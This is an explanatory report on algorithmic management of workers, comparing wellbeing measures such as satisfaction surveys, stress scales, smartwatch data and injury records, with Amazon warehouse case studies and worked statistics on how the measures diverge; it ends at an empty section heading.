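# Which wellbeing measures AI systems that manage workers should aim for when the measures disagree

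## How software manages workers and what it is told to aim for

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning, monitoring, evaluating and sanctioning. The term first belonged to gig platforms, where an app takes the place of a supervisor. Eurofound (2026), in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, now finds the practice in ordinary employment too, above all in finance, information and communications, and transport. (Eurofound is the EU agency that studies working conditions.)

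Software that sets workers' pace and hours affects their wellbeing. If an employer wants the software to serve wellbeing as well as output, someone has to express wellbeing in a form a computer can use, which in practice means a number. Any such number is a wellbeing measure. Examples include workers' ratings of their own satisfaction or stress and an employer's count of injuries. These measures sometimes diverge, meaning that one improves while another worsens, for the same workers or for different groups of them. When that happens, the designer has to choose between them.

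The definition of algorithmic management covers a lot of ordinary software. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), counts software that only collects data on workers. Eurofound's literature review, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, includes both simple rule-based programs and systems that learn from data. This breadth seems right here, since a simple rule can set a punishing pace as easily as a system that learns. A managing system is the software that directs or evaluates a particular group of workers.

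### The loop

Most systems that manage workers run in a loop. They collect data on the work, predict things like how many orders will arrive by six o'clock or how long a delivery will take, and assign tasks or set a pace accordingly. They then compare what each worker did with the plan. The system or a human manager rewards or penalises the worker based on that comparison, and the worker's next actions provide new data. Some systems cover only part of this loop; a rota tool, for example, may stop after publishing the shifts.

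The use of software to manage warehouse workers is well documented, mainly because of Amazon. Each worker in the company's French warehouses carries a scanner, and Amazon uses the scan records to measure each person's productivity, quality and periods of inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a notice from CNIL, France's data protection authority. Amazon says its systems shift workload between teams when orders peak, so someone picking goods off the shelves may be switched to packing them.

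The majority staff of the US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) interviewed Amazon workers for a December 2024 report. One picker said the expected pace was 450 items an hour, and three others said 350. Another worker, whose workstation timed the gap between scans, had to average 13 seconds or less, including any time he spent stretching, in the toilet or dealing with a broken machine. Evaluation goes on all day. A dashboard lets managers compare workers' rates with goals set by corporate systems, and one packer received a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked eighth out of 63. Amazon runs contests with small prizes for fast workers and disciplines those who cannot keep up.

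Amazon disputes part of this account and has repeatedly said that it has no fixed quotas. But the committee has fairly strong evidence that Amazon sets productivity targets. Besides the interviews, it had a spreadsheet of one day's data from one site, with productivity goals for each role and internal references suggesting that managers at more than 60 facilities use the same document. The committee concedes that these targets are not "fixed", since they change with the season and the building.

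Software manages a delivery courier through a phone app. The app typically records where the courier is, which offers the courier accepts and how long each leg takes. It predicts when the restaurant will have the food ready and how long the ride will last, then offers the order to a nearby courier for a fee. The arrival time that the app has promised the customer sets the pace, so couriers have no posted work rate to dispute. The app may also score couriers on lateness, refusals and customer ratings. Some platforms let couriers with good scores choose shifts first, and send those with bad scores fewer offers or close their accounts.

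In a call centre, software predicts the number of calls for each part of the day, builds the rota from that forecast, and routes each incoming call to an agent. It logs how long the call lasts and how long the agent takes to be ready for the next one. Newer tools also transcribe the conversation and score it, for instance on whether the agent kept to the script and sounded friendly. A team leader uses the scores for coaching, bonuses or warnings.

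If a system bases next month's expected rate on this month's performance, workers who hurry to meet the target raise it for everybody. Outsiders can rarely check whether a given employer's software works this way, but one Amazon worker told the Senate committee that managers push people who hit their target to beat their own best rate.

### How common it is

The closest thing to a census of how employers use software to manage workers is the survey behind the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which covers over 6,000 firms in six countries. Between June and August 2024, mid-level managers reported whether their firms used software for any of 15 tasks, from allocating schedules to keeping a leaderboard. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used it for at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

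Those totals hide a larger difference in what firms use the software for. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, gives the survey's figures for particular uses:

| Use of software | US firms | Firms in the four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
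| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |

Two thirds of the American firms surveyed use software to sanction workers, compared with one in twenty-five of the European firms. Stan attributes the gap to law. That may be right, but the OECD brief lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and dialogue between the two sides as possible reasons for low adoption, and a single survey cannot separate their effects. The figures also come from managers, who reported only whether their firm has a tool, so they do not measure how many workers the tools affect.

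A Eurobarometer survey (the EU's regular opinion poll) from October 2026 gives newer figures for smaller European firms. *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The survey's figure for performance monitoring was 36%, and for logistics, planning and scheduling it was 30%. EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the companies polled, while *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) presents it as a share of the users. The second reading must be right, because the figure for customer service was 47%, which is more than the 42% of companies that use these tools at all. Roughly 15% of the companies therefore monitor performance this way.

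In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures can understate the software's influence, because a supervisor who passes on a target from a dashboard is taking a decision even though the target came from the software.

Surveys of workers give lower figures for the use of this software than surveys of managers. In Eurofound's 2024 data, 19% of EU employees said that software tracks their performance, 18% that it assigns their tasks and 10% that it sets their hours. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 70,316 people across the EU, which found that 24% of workers have their working time allocated automatically. That is more than double Eurofound's 10% for what looks like the same practice.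 Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

A system's objective is the quantity it is designed to maximize or minimize. A constraint is a limit it must respect while doing so. Some constraints are floors, minimum levels that a measure may not fall below, however much the system would gain on other measures.

Objectives and constraints affect schedules differently. Suppose a scheduling program has to minimise labour cost while leaving at least eleven hours' rest between shifts. It will never schedule only ten hours, but it will schedule exactly eleven whenever that saves a euro, because its objective gives no value to a twelfth hour. If rest is also part of the objective, the program will schedule more of it when the extra rest is worth the added labour cost. A person has to choose how much cost to accept for each extra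 hour.

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something nobody can observe directly or in time. Systems that manage workers rely on proxies, such as items per hour for useful work, customers' star ratings for good service, and a silent scanner for an idle worker, who may in fact be clearing a jam. Amazon's French warehouses had a "Stow Machine Gun" indicator, which flagged an error when someone storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. Very fast scanning was a proxy for goods in the wrong place. Managing systems rarely flag workers for going too fast, but this indicator is meant to keep the stock accurate, and any physical strain it spares workers is a side effect. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* recounts that CNIL held this indicator and two for inactivity unlawful, but France's highest administrative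 court reversed it on all three in December 2025.

People also weigh objectives against constraints when they decide what the software may require of workers. In 2020 an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, looked at two temporary pandemic policies: more time off, and a pause in discipline for workers who missed speed requirements. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, which draws on the Senate committee's report, the study found that both policies lowered injury risk, and it recommended making them permanent. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity. Amazon rejects the premise of the committee's report, arguing that if it were true, injuries would have gone up as the company got faster. That argument addresses what causes injuries, but not the committee's account that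 leaders chose productivity over lower injury risk when they thought the two conflicted.

### What the systems aim for now

Employers seldom publish the formula inside a managing system, so outsiders have to infer the objective from what the software counts and rewards. In warehouses, the objective appears to be units per hour. Many Amazon workstations run games in which workers advance by working faster. According to an internal audit tool that one low-level manager showed to committee staff, the games increased productivity by 20% over time. The likely objectives are delivery time and cost for couriers, and call length and customer ratings for call-centre agents.

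The OECD's list of 15 uses shows roughly where wellbeing comes in. Two of them, monitoring fatigue or alertness and monitoring health and safety, concern the worker's own condition. None of the uses under instruction or evaluation mentions that condition. The survey had no category for software that assigns tasks in a way that protects workers' backs, or that lowers a site's rating for exhausting its workers. Such software may exist, but it was evidently not common enough to be listed.

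Software that manages workers mostly treats wellbeing as a constraint, such as a legal limit on hours, displays it as a measurement for someone to read, or leaves it out. Constraints outside the software are easy to ignore. Amazon's written policy forbids prizes that encourage employees to work faster, but the Senate committee found speed contests at some warehouses. Measuring wellbeing also raises problems. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that some systems collect data they should not, including data on mental health. Among managers who use these tools, 27% told the OECD that they had seen inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health.

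Evidence from workers is consistent with this. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), who used the same survey as Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, link algorithmic management to less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. It is most strongly linked to lost discretion and harder work where software directs how to do a task and how fast. What the software does seems to matter a good deal. Eurofound found that automated performance monitoring makes the effects of an already strained job somewhat worse, that automated task allocation neither worsens nor eases them, and that automated scheduling may ease them slightly. These are correlations, and employers may well install monitoring where the work was already hard.

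### Four kinds of wellbeing

Satisfaction is a worker's overall judgement of their job or life, usually given on a numbered scale. Stress is a worker's report of feeling strained or overwhelmed, not bodily signs such as heart rate. Health is the condition of body and mind, which an employer mostly sees through injuries, illness and sick leave. Autonomy is the control a worker actually has over how, when and how fast to work, so an app that offers many options does not provide it if all of them are bad.

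Pay and job security also matter, and Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) includes earnings and prospects among its seven dimensions of job quality. It is simpler to treat pay and security as conditions that affect all four kinds of wellbeing. A courier who cannot predict next week's income will probably report more stress, and will also ride when ill.

It matters little which of the four measures a system aims for when they all move together, as they sometimes do. In a Norwegian survey by Hilde Nagell, summarised by the think tank FEPS, algorithmic management was associated with lower autonomy, lower satisfaction and higher stress. The surveys of finance and manufacturing in the OECD's *AI and work* had more mixed results. Three in five workers who use AI said that it had increased their enjoyment of work, but among workers who reported that AI at their workplace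 collects data, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform. The two groups are not identical, so these results only hint that the measures diverge. If both enjoyment and pressure rose in the same workplace, a system that aimed for enjoyment could score well without reducing the pressure.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, so that law will not settle the matter for the designer. Three questions remain open. What should the system aim for when no single number covers all four kinds of wellbeing? Who decides that: the employer, the software vendor, the workers or the state? Once the system is running, how can anyone notice that the chosen measure has stopped tracking the other kinds of wellbeing?

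## How wellbeing at work is measured and how far the measures agree

Satisfaction, stress, health and autonomy tend to be correlated, but only loosely. One reason is that a job can be satisfying and still be bad for the back. Another is that the instruments differ in what they include, how quickly they respond to change and how easily people can raise or lower the scores.

| Instrument | What goes in | How it becomes a number | How soon it reacts | What can distort it |
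|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction question | One answer on a short scale | Team average, or share of favourable answers | Within a day, if the employer asks daily | Fear, coaching by managers, haste, unhappy workers leaving |
| Stress scale | Several answers about a recent period | Sum of the answers | Days to weeks | Poor recall, different ideas of what "stress" means |
| Burnout scale | Answers about how often the worker feels drained or detached | Separate average for each part of the scale | Months | As for stress; the worst affected may be off sick |
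| Wearable sensor | Heart rate and movement | The maker's formula, often secret | Minutes | Exercise, excitement, gaps in the data |
| Injury record | Injuries that meet a legal definition | Cases per 100 full-time workers a year | Months to years | Unreported injuries, chance at small sites |
| Sickness absence | Days off sick | Share of scheduled days | Weeks to months | Sick pay rules, penalties for absence |
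| Quit rate | Resignations | Resignations divided by average headcount | Months | Other jobs nearby, how the employer records departures |
| Autonomy scale | Answers about control over order, method and speed | Average of the answers | As soon as the rules of the job change | Low expectations, choices that carry a penalty |

Most measures that change within days are easy to influence or hard to interpret, while counts of clear-cut events, such as injuries, show changes late.

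### Satisfaction: Amazon's daily question

Amazon surveys its employees every day through a programme called Connections. *Amazon wants to know how employees are feeling* (Zarya, 2015) reports that the questions cover topics such as job satisfaction, leadership and training, and that warehouse staff were answering them before office staff were. Ladders, a careers site that drew on reporting by the news site Recode, says the topics range from the employee's manager to the cleanliness of the bathrooms. According to an Amazon spokesperson cited in *Amazon often says its employees are satisfied* (Del Rey, 2024), managers see only combined results, and only for teams of at least four. Because the same questions are repeated regularly, managers can follow trends and deal with problems sooner than a yearly survey would allow.

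Amazon also cites the results in public. In 2021 Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, objected to press accounts of how the company treats workers and said that 94% of the warehouse employees it had surveyed would recommend it as a place to work, according to Fortune (2021).

Employees have told Del Rey for years to be sceptical of these numbers. Some doubt that their answers are anonymous in a small team, and with reason. If a team of four averages 4 out of 5, and the manager is sure that three of them gave 5, the manager can work out that the fourth gave 1. Some managers coach their staff on how to answer, and one employee said of a manager that "she regularly bullies us to give better scores". Some employees hold back criticism to protect a manager they like from blame for things outside that manager's control. A manager and an employee told Recode that people in warehouses often pick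 the top answer just to get on with the day.

Amazon replied that its policy forbids managers to influence answers, that employees may skip any question, and that these anecdotes do not reflect most people's experience. The anecdotes can't establish how many answers are affected. But fear, coaching, loyalty and haste all push the score up, so its level, such as the 94%, is harder to believe than a change in it. A drop from one month to the next is still informative if the inflation stays constant, but the inflation probably won't stay constant once managers' own standing depends on the score, because they then have more reason to coach employees.

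Workers' answers also depend on who runs the survey. *Pain Points* (2023), from the University of Illinois Chicago's Center for Urban Economic Development, reports a survey of 1,484 current Amazon warehouse workers that found connections between the intensity of the work, electronic monitoring and workers' health. A university can't discipline the workers, so fear should affect their answers less than in an employer's survey, but workers with a grievance may be more willing to take part.

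### Scales for stress, burnout and autonomy

Researchers often prefer scales, which combine the answers to several related questions, because one hasty or misread answer can spoil a single-question measure. The Perceived Stress Scale, one of the most common, has ten questions about the past month, such as how often the person felt nervous or unable to cope. Each answer scores 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 40. The Maslach Burnout Inventory measures burnout, which develops more slowly than stress. It has separate scores for exhaustion, for cynicism about the work or the people it serves, and for a sense of achievement. An employer who averages the three scores can't tell whether a worker is exhausted or cynical.

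Scales also have weaknesses. Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, warn that people answer carelessly, understand the same question differently and misremember how they felt. Asking people several times a day how they feel at that moment can reduce the memory problem, but it interrupts their work. Ten questions might take two minutes, long enough for the Amazon worker who had to average 13 seconds between scans to fall nine items behind.

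An autonomy scale describes the job more than the worker's feelings about it. Workers typically report whether they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. Their answers can change as soon as an employer installs software that dictates the order of tasks. The answers are still easy to misread. A courier who may refuse any delivery, but gets fewer offers after refusing, can truthfully report having a choice. Asking what happens after a refusal would better measure how much control the courier really has.

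Large surveys rarely have room for detailed measures. *Surveillance and Monitoring of Remote Workers* (Pesole, 2023) analyses 27,250 interviews that EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, commissioned in 2022. The survey measured autonomy with a single yes-or-no item. About 17% of workers reported a lack of autonomy or influence over their work, and 45% reported severe time pressure or overload. These are two of the survey's six items on psychosocial risks, which are features of work, such as heavy demands with little control, that can harm mental or physical health.

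### A smartwatch against the wearer's own report

Sensors seem to avoid these problems, since a watch can collect data without asking workers questions or interrupting them. Employers don't use them much yet. In the 2022 survey, 9% of workers said digital technology at work monitored things like their heart rate, blood pressure or posture. According to an EU-OSHA infographic, the share was 7% in the agency's *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), a survey of more than 28,000 people.

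Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, tested how well a smartwatch's stress scores match the stress its wearer reports. Students in Dutch higher education wore a Garmin smartwatch for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones, each time rating the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100, using a proprietary formula based on heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, and activity.

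For each survey, the researchers averaged the watch's scores over the surrounding half hour. They checked whether a student's watch score was higher when they felt more stressed than usual, and did the same for tiredness using the watch's "body battery" score. For sleep, they compared how well students said they had slept with the hours the watch recorded. The analyses covered up to 781 students (730 for stress, 709 for sleep).

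| Student's report | Watch's measure | Standardised association | What one more point on the student's 1–7 scale goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling stressed | Stress score, 0–100 | 0.026 | 0.5 points more |
| Feeling tired | Body battery, 0–100 | −0.082 | 1.6 points less |
| Having slept well | Hours asleep | 0.26 | 20 minutes more |

A standardised association of 1 or −1 would mean perfect agreement within each student, and 0 would mean no agreement. The sign for tiredness is negative because a tired person should have less battery left. The watch's measurements matched the students' ratings reasonably well for sleep, even though the students rated its quality and the watch measured its length, but very badly for stress. The watch's stress score would be expected to rise by about 3 points out of 100 when a student went from "not at all" stressed to "very much". The time of day mattered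 far more, with scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning.

The spread around that tiny average in the researchers' model implies that for roughly a third of students, the watch score fell rather than rose when they felt more stressed. The team tried 15 ways of matching the watch data to the surveys, using windows of 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after each prompt, and the findings didn't change.

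In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, points out that a heart beats faster from excitement as well as from fear, which may partly explain the poor agreement. The body can also be under strain without the person feeling stressed. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same model of watch showed raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The formula also looks odd, because about 57% of all the scores were 25 or lower, the range Garmin labels as rest, and many were exactly 25. The researchers speculate that Garmin wants to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed.

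The students' own reports partly explain the poor match. A single question is a crude measure of stress, and the average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, which leaves little variation for any watch to match. The watch could still be useful, since it may register bodily strain that people fail to notice. But an employer who replaced the question with the watch would be measuring something else.

Students may also differ from workers. Those in the original sample were 22.5 years old on average, and about four fifths were women. The study excluded people with moderate or severe depression and several other mental health problems. Workers under heavy pressure might report a wider range of stress, which would make agreement easier to detect. Physical work would make it harder to detect, because the watch gives no stress score during physical activity. A warehouse picker's scores could come mainly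 from breaks. The researchers also had no say over the students' pay, so the students had less reason than employees to hide how they felt. Among workers, the watch would still have trouble telling excitement from stress, and software that infers stress from a call-centre agent's voice has a similar problem.

Workers may not accept a sensor's measure of their wellbeing. Kawakami and colleagues showed sketches of wellbeing sensors to 33 people, including some who would choose such tools, some who would build them and some who would be monitored by them. Participants disagreed with the definition of wellbeing used in the tools, and with each other about what the word should mean. They also feared that employers would use the data for other purposes. If workers expect this, some will leave wearable sensors at home, and the people missing from the data may well be those under most strain.

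### Injuries, absences and quits

Records of events, such as injuries, don't depend on anyone's mood. In the United States, the standard injury rate is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker off the job.

Injury rates can change by chance. In Pesole's data, 5% of workers reported a work-related accident or injury in the past year. At that rate, a site with 200 workers would expect ten a year. If injuries are independent, the site will record between 4 and 16 in about 19 years out of 20, even if the danger stays the same, so a fall from 13 to 8 may be due to chance. Injury rates also depend on whether people report injuries and how they classify them. A bonus for an injury-free month gives a whole team a reason not to report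 injuries, and serious and minor injuries can move in opposite directions, as they have in warehouses.

Sickness absence reacts faster, and payroll records already include it at no extra cost, but it depends on both workers' health and their freedom to stay at home. If an employer starts to penalise absence, the rate will fall because people work while ill, and for a while that will look exactly like better health. A more generous sick-pay policy can raise absence and improve health at the same time.

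The quit rate is useful because workers give something up when they leave, so few do it carelessly. But it depends heavily on what other jobs are available, and a low rate in a town with one large employer is weak evidence about the job. The records can also mix different kinds of departure. A New York Times investigation of a single warehouse, carried on the site of SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, reported that Amazon's management system "burned through workers" during the pandemic and fired some by mistake. According to Fortune, Bezos said that Amazon dismisses only 2.6% of workers for being unable to do the job. That figure excludes workers who resigned, including those who resigned because they couldn't keep up.

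Quits also distort the other measures, because people who leave stop answering surveys. Suppose 80 workers rate their satisfaction at 4 out of 5 and 20 rate it at 1. The average is 3.4. If the unhappy 20 resign, it rises to 4.0, though nobody's job has improved. Sensors, stress scales and absence records also stop covering people who leave. An employer can correct for part of this distortion by following the same people over time and keeping the last answers of those who left.

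### One practice set against several measures

Instead of comparing instruments directly, researchers can take a single management practice and see how several measures vary with it.

For software that directs manual work, the measures mostly agree. In a paper for the Joint Research Centre (the European Commission's science service), Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found that the links between algorithmic management and lost autonomy, missed breaks and stress seem to add up, with workers subject to several practices faring worse. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sorted workers in the same EU-wide survey by the combination of practices they face. About 7%, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, have software that tracks their location and directs their work. About 2% face every form of monitoring and algorithmic management in the survey. Both groups reported more stress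 and less autonomy. A further 9%, typically in finance and insurance, have software that monitors their activity and evaluates them, but showed no significant harm.

The country matters as well. Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the harmful associations almost only in central and eastern member states, while the associations in western ones were generally neutral. They think labour market institutions explain the difference. That is plausible, but employers in the two regions may also use the software in different jobs.

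The measures diverge more in the EU-OSHA data. Pesole counted yes answers to build three indexes: surveillance and algorithmic management (0 to 6), psychosocial risks (0 to 6) and health problems (0 to 7). Each extra point on the surveillance and algorithmic management index went with 21% more psychosocial risks and 16.5% more health problems, as Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, an editorial in the *Scandinavian Journal of Work, Environment & Health*.

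The health index gives an infection, a headache and an accident the same weight, so a rise means more complaints, not necessarily more serious ones. It can also hide complaints that move in opposite directions. Pesole found that workers who used more digital technologies reported more fatigue, headaches and eyestrain, but less muscle and joint pain and fewer accidents. They also faced more time pressure, but less harassment and violence. Laptops counted as a technology, so some of this surely reflects the difference between desk and manual work. Still, muscle and joint pain fell steeply with the number of technologies used in industries like farming, manufacturing and transport, where machines may be taking over some of the lifting.

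EU-OSHA compared two car-industry companies, and the measures disagreed at one of them. At the Italian company, where workers had helped to develop and introduce the technology, stress was lower and satisfaction higher even though the work had become more intense. The Belgian company took a rigid, top-down approach and did worse. The two companies also differ in size and in their place in the supply chain, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of involving workers. It suggests, though, that an employer who tracks only stress and satisfaction could miss that work is becoming more intense.

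Bowdler and colleagues base their editorial on a review by PEROSH (2025), a partnership of European research institutes. The review covered 39 studies from 2022 to 2024, which often found heavier demands together with less autonomy and less support from coworkers. Bowdler and colleagues describe the evidence of benefits as limited and largely theoretical. They also cite a survey of 5,141 Nordic workers in which stress was nearly twice as high under intensive algorithmic management as in workplaces without it.

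All these survey results are associations, and they could mislead. The same person usually reports both the software and the stress, so a gloomy respondent may exaggerate both. *A review on health and well-being at work* (Sonnentag, 2023) notes that studies which follow people over time find that health and wellbeing affect people's work situation as well as the reverse. Tired workers, for instance, may have fewer chances to move to a better-run employer. Bowdler and colleagues call for more studies that follow workers over time, and add that researchers still lack a standard way to measure how intensively an employer uses algorithmic management. Two surveys can therefore disagree about its effects simply because they counted different software.

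### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Job satisfaction and health are the most studied pair of measures. A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). The best-known estimate of the correlation between these two, now two decades old, is 0.31, or 0.37 after correcting for measurement error and similar flaws. It pools 485 studies with 267,995 participants. The corrected figure is higher for burnout (0.48) and depression (0.43), and lower for self-reported physical illness (0.29).

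Newer research doesn't point to a closer link. *Mental health variables associated with job satisfaction*, which pools 112 studies of nurses, found a small negative correlation between mental health problems and job satisfaction.

Researchers in this field regard a correlation of 0.3 as strong, and it is strong evidence for deciding whether dissatisfaction is a health issue. It is much weaker support for aiming at satisfaction and assuming that health will follow. Suppose an employer could score every possible work schedule on satisfaction and on health, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.3 and follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two variables). The employer picks a schedule that is two standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average on satisfaction. Only about one schedule in 44 scores that high.

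If satisfaction and health have a correlation of 0.3, a schedule that scores 2 standard deviations above average on satisfaction is expected to score only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average on health. Health scores vary around that expected score with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. Average health is therefore 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63 of these standard deviations below the expected score, and about 26% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The schedule therefore has roughly a one in four chance of being worse than average for health.

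A schedule picked at random would carry a 50% risk, so aiming for satisfaction does help. But the correlation would need to be about 0.64 for the risk to fall to 5%. Siepe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.026 for stress, which by the same arithmetic gives a risk of 48%, almost as high as for a random schedule.

The example's correlation of 0.31 comes from comparing people, and it may not hold when an employer compares schedules for the same people. The correlation between schedules could be higher if longer breaks improve both satisfaction and health, or it could just as well be negative if the schedules differ in how much well-paid night work they include.

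### Why the measures disagree

Wellbeing measures disagree for four common reasons, which need different remedies. Buying a better instrument, which may be an employer's first instinct, helps only if the instrument was at fault.

Random measurement error in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. Asking more questions over more days raises reliability. For satisfaction and health, however, correcting for random error only raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.37, which lowers the risk in the schedule example from 26% to 21%. Random error evidently explains only a small part of the disagreement. Some other errors make measures agree too closely. For example, a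 worker in a bad mood may give low ratings to both their job and their health, which is a good reason to compare survey answers with records of events.

Wellbeing measures can disagree because they cover different aspects of a worker's life. *Synthesizing the Ambivalent Effects of Algorithmic Management on Workers' Well-Being* (Abramova and Voronin, 2025) sorts the research on platform work into psychological, social, physical and economic wellbeing, plus "eudaimonic" wellbeing, which concerns meaning and purpose. A worker can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by enjoying the company of colleagues while having a sore back. Even perfectly accurate measures would still disagree in such cases. Someone then has to decide how much of one kind of wellbeing is worth giving up for another, because data can't settle that question.

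Measures of wellbeing can disagree because they change over different time spans. A new bonus for fast work may raise satisfaction this week, exhaustion in three months and back injuries next year. An employer who compares all three in the first month will conclude that the bonus is good for everybody. The employer can avoid this mistake by comparing this month's satisfaction with later injuries and absences before judging the bonus, but workers are getting hurt in the meantime.

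An average can improve while some workers get worse off. If software moves the unpopular shifts from 70 day workers to 30 night workers, mean satisfaction may go up while the night workers' health declines. Two measures may also cover different people. Jeff Bezos's figure of 94% who would recommend Amazon to a friend came from warehouse staff, whereas the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, found that over three quarters of the Amazon office employees in its survey would not recommend that a friend apply. The second survey was about an order to return to the office five days a week, which probably drew angry respondents. Both numbers could be accurate, but neither is much evidence about the other group.

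Splitting the results by shift, job and contract type reveals this kind of disagreement, but only when the groups are large enough. Amazon's minimum of four people per team protects individuals who answer honestly, but it also means that if a new schedule harms three night cleaners, their answers will either be withheld or be averaged with those of a larger team.

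## Warehouses, where fewer serious injuries came with more minor ones

An overall injury rate can hide differences between serious and minor injuries. Amazon's robotic warehouses have had fewer serious injuries than its traditional ones but more minor injuries, so whether robots make the work safer depends on which injuries count. Amazon's researchers also spent years studying whether the pace of work was hurting people, and a Senate investigation has made part of that research public.

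### Robots and two kinds of injury

In a traditional warehouse, pickers walk the aisles to find goods. In a robotic one, robots bring tall containers of goods to pickers at workstations, often one straight after another. This spares pickers most of the walking and some heavy lifting, but it also removes the pauses that walking gave them.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compares injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made the employee miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no missed work. The data cover more than 140 warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones,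 Study Finds*.

Robotic and traditional sites also differ in other ways, such as the goods they hold. In a working-paper version, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) call their method "difference-in-differences-in-differences". Such methods measure how the gap between two groups changes with circumstances, for example between ordinary and busy weeks, so any constant difference between the groups cancels out.

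Non-severe injuries at robotic sites rose most in busy periods, such as the winter holidays and Amazon's Prime Day sale. The robots are there all year, so their presence alone can't explain a seasonal rise. The researchers attribute the extra minor injuries at least partly to the faster pace. That is plausible, though busy periods also bring new hires and longer hours.

Many employers' safety targets count only injuries that make someone miss a day of work. Suppose a traditional site has five severe and five non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers, and a robotic site differs from it by the percentages in the study.

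| Injuries per 100 workers a year | Traditional site | Robotic site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (worker misses work) | 5 | 3 | −40% |
| Non-severe | 5 | 8.85 | +77% |
| All | 10 | 11.85 | +18.5% |

A manager with a lost-workday target would report a 40% improvement, while a manager with a target for all injuries would report that safety got worse. Combining the two counts means deciding how many sprains are as bad as one broken bone. In this example, the robotic site is safer overall if a severe injury is at least 1.9 times as bad as a non-severe one (3.85 / 2). Most people would probably accept that ratio for a fracture, but perhaps not when the "minor" injury is a strain that turns into chronic pain.

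Employers also have some control over which category an injury falls into. A picker's strained wrist counts as severe if the picker stays at home for two days, but as non-severe if the site finds the picker light work for those days. Robotic sites may have more light work to offer, which would lower the count of severe injuries and raise the count of non-severe ones without any change in safety. But that wouldn't easily explain why non-severe injuries rise in busy periods.

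Different definitions of a serious injury also help to reconcile the study with earlier reporting. The news organisation Reveal analysed records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Reveal's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, defines serious injuries as those requiring days off or job restrictions. Reveal therefore counts a strain that led to light duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues count it as non-severe. Amazon disputed Reveal's classification and said that the time it gives people to recover inflated the numbers.

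Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost work time than its other sites. But the other sites include warehouses for large items, so the difference may have causes unrelated to robots.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports that people who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than working at an older site. They also described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate elsewhere, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". People who post about their jobs aren't a random sample, but the posts suggest that robotic sites would score better on a survey about physical effort and traditional sites would score better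 on one about pressure or boredom.

### What happened when Amazon eased the pressure

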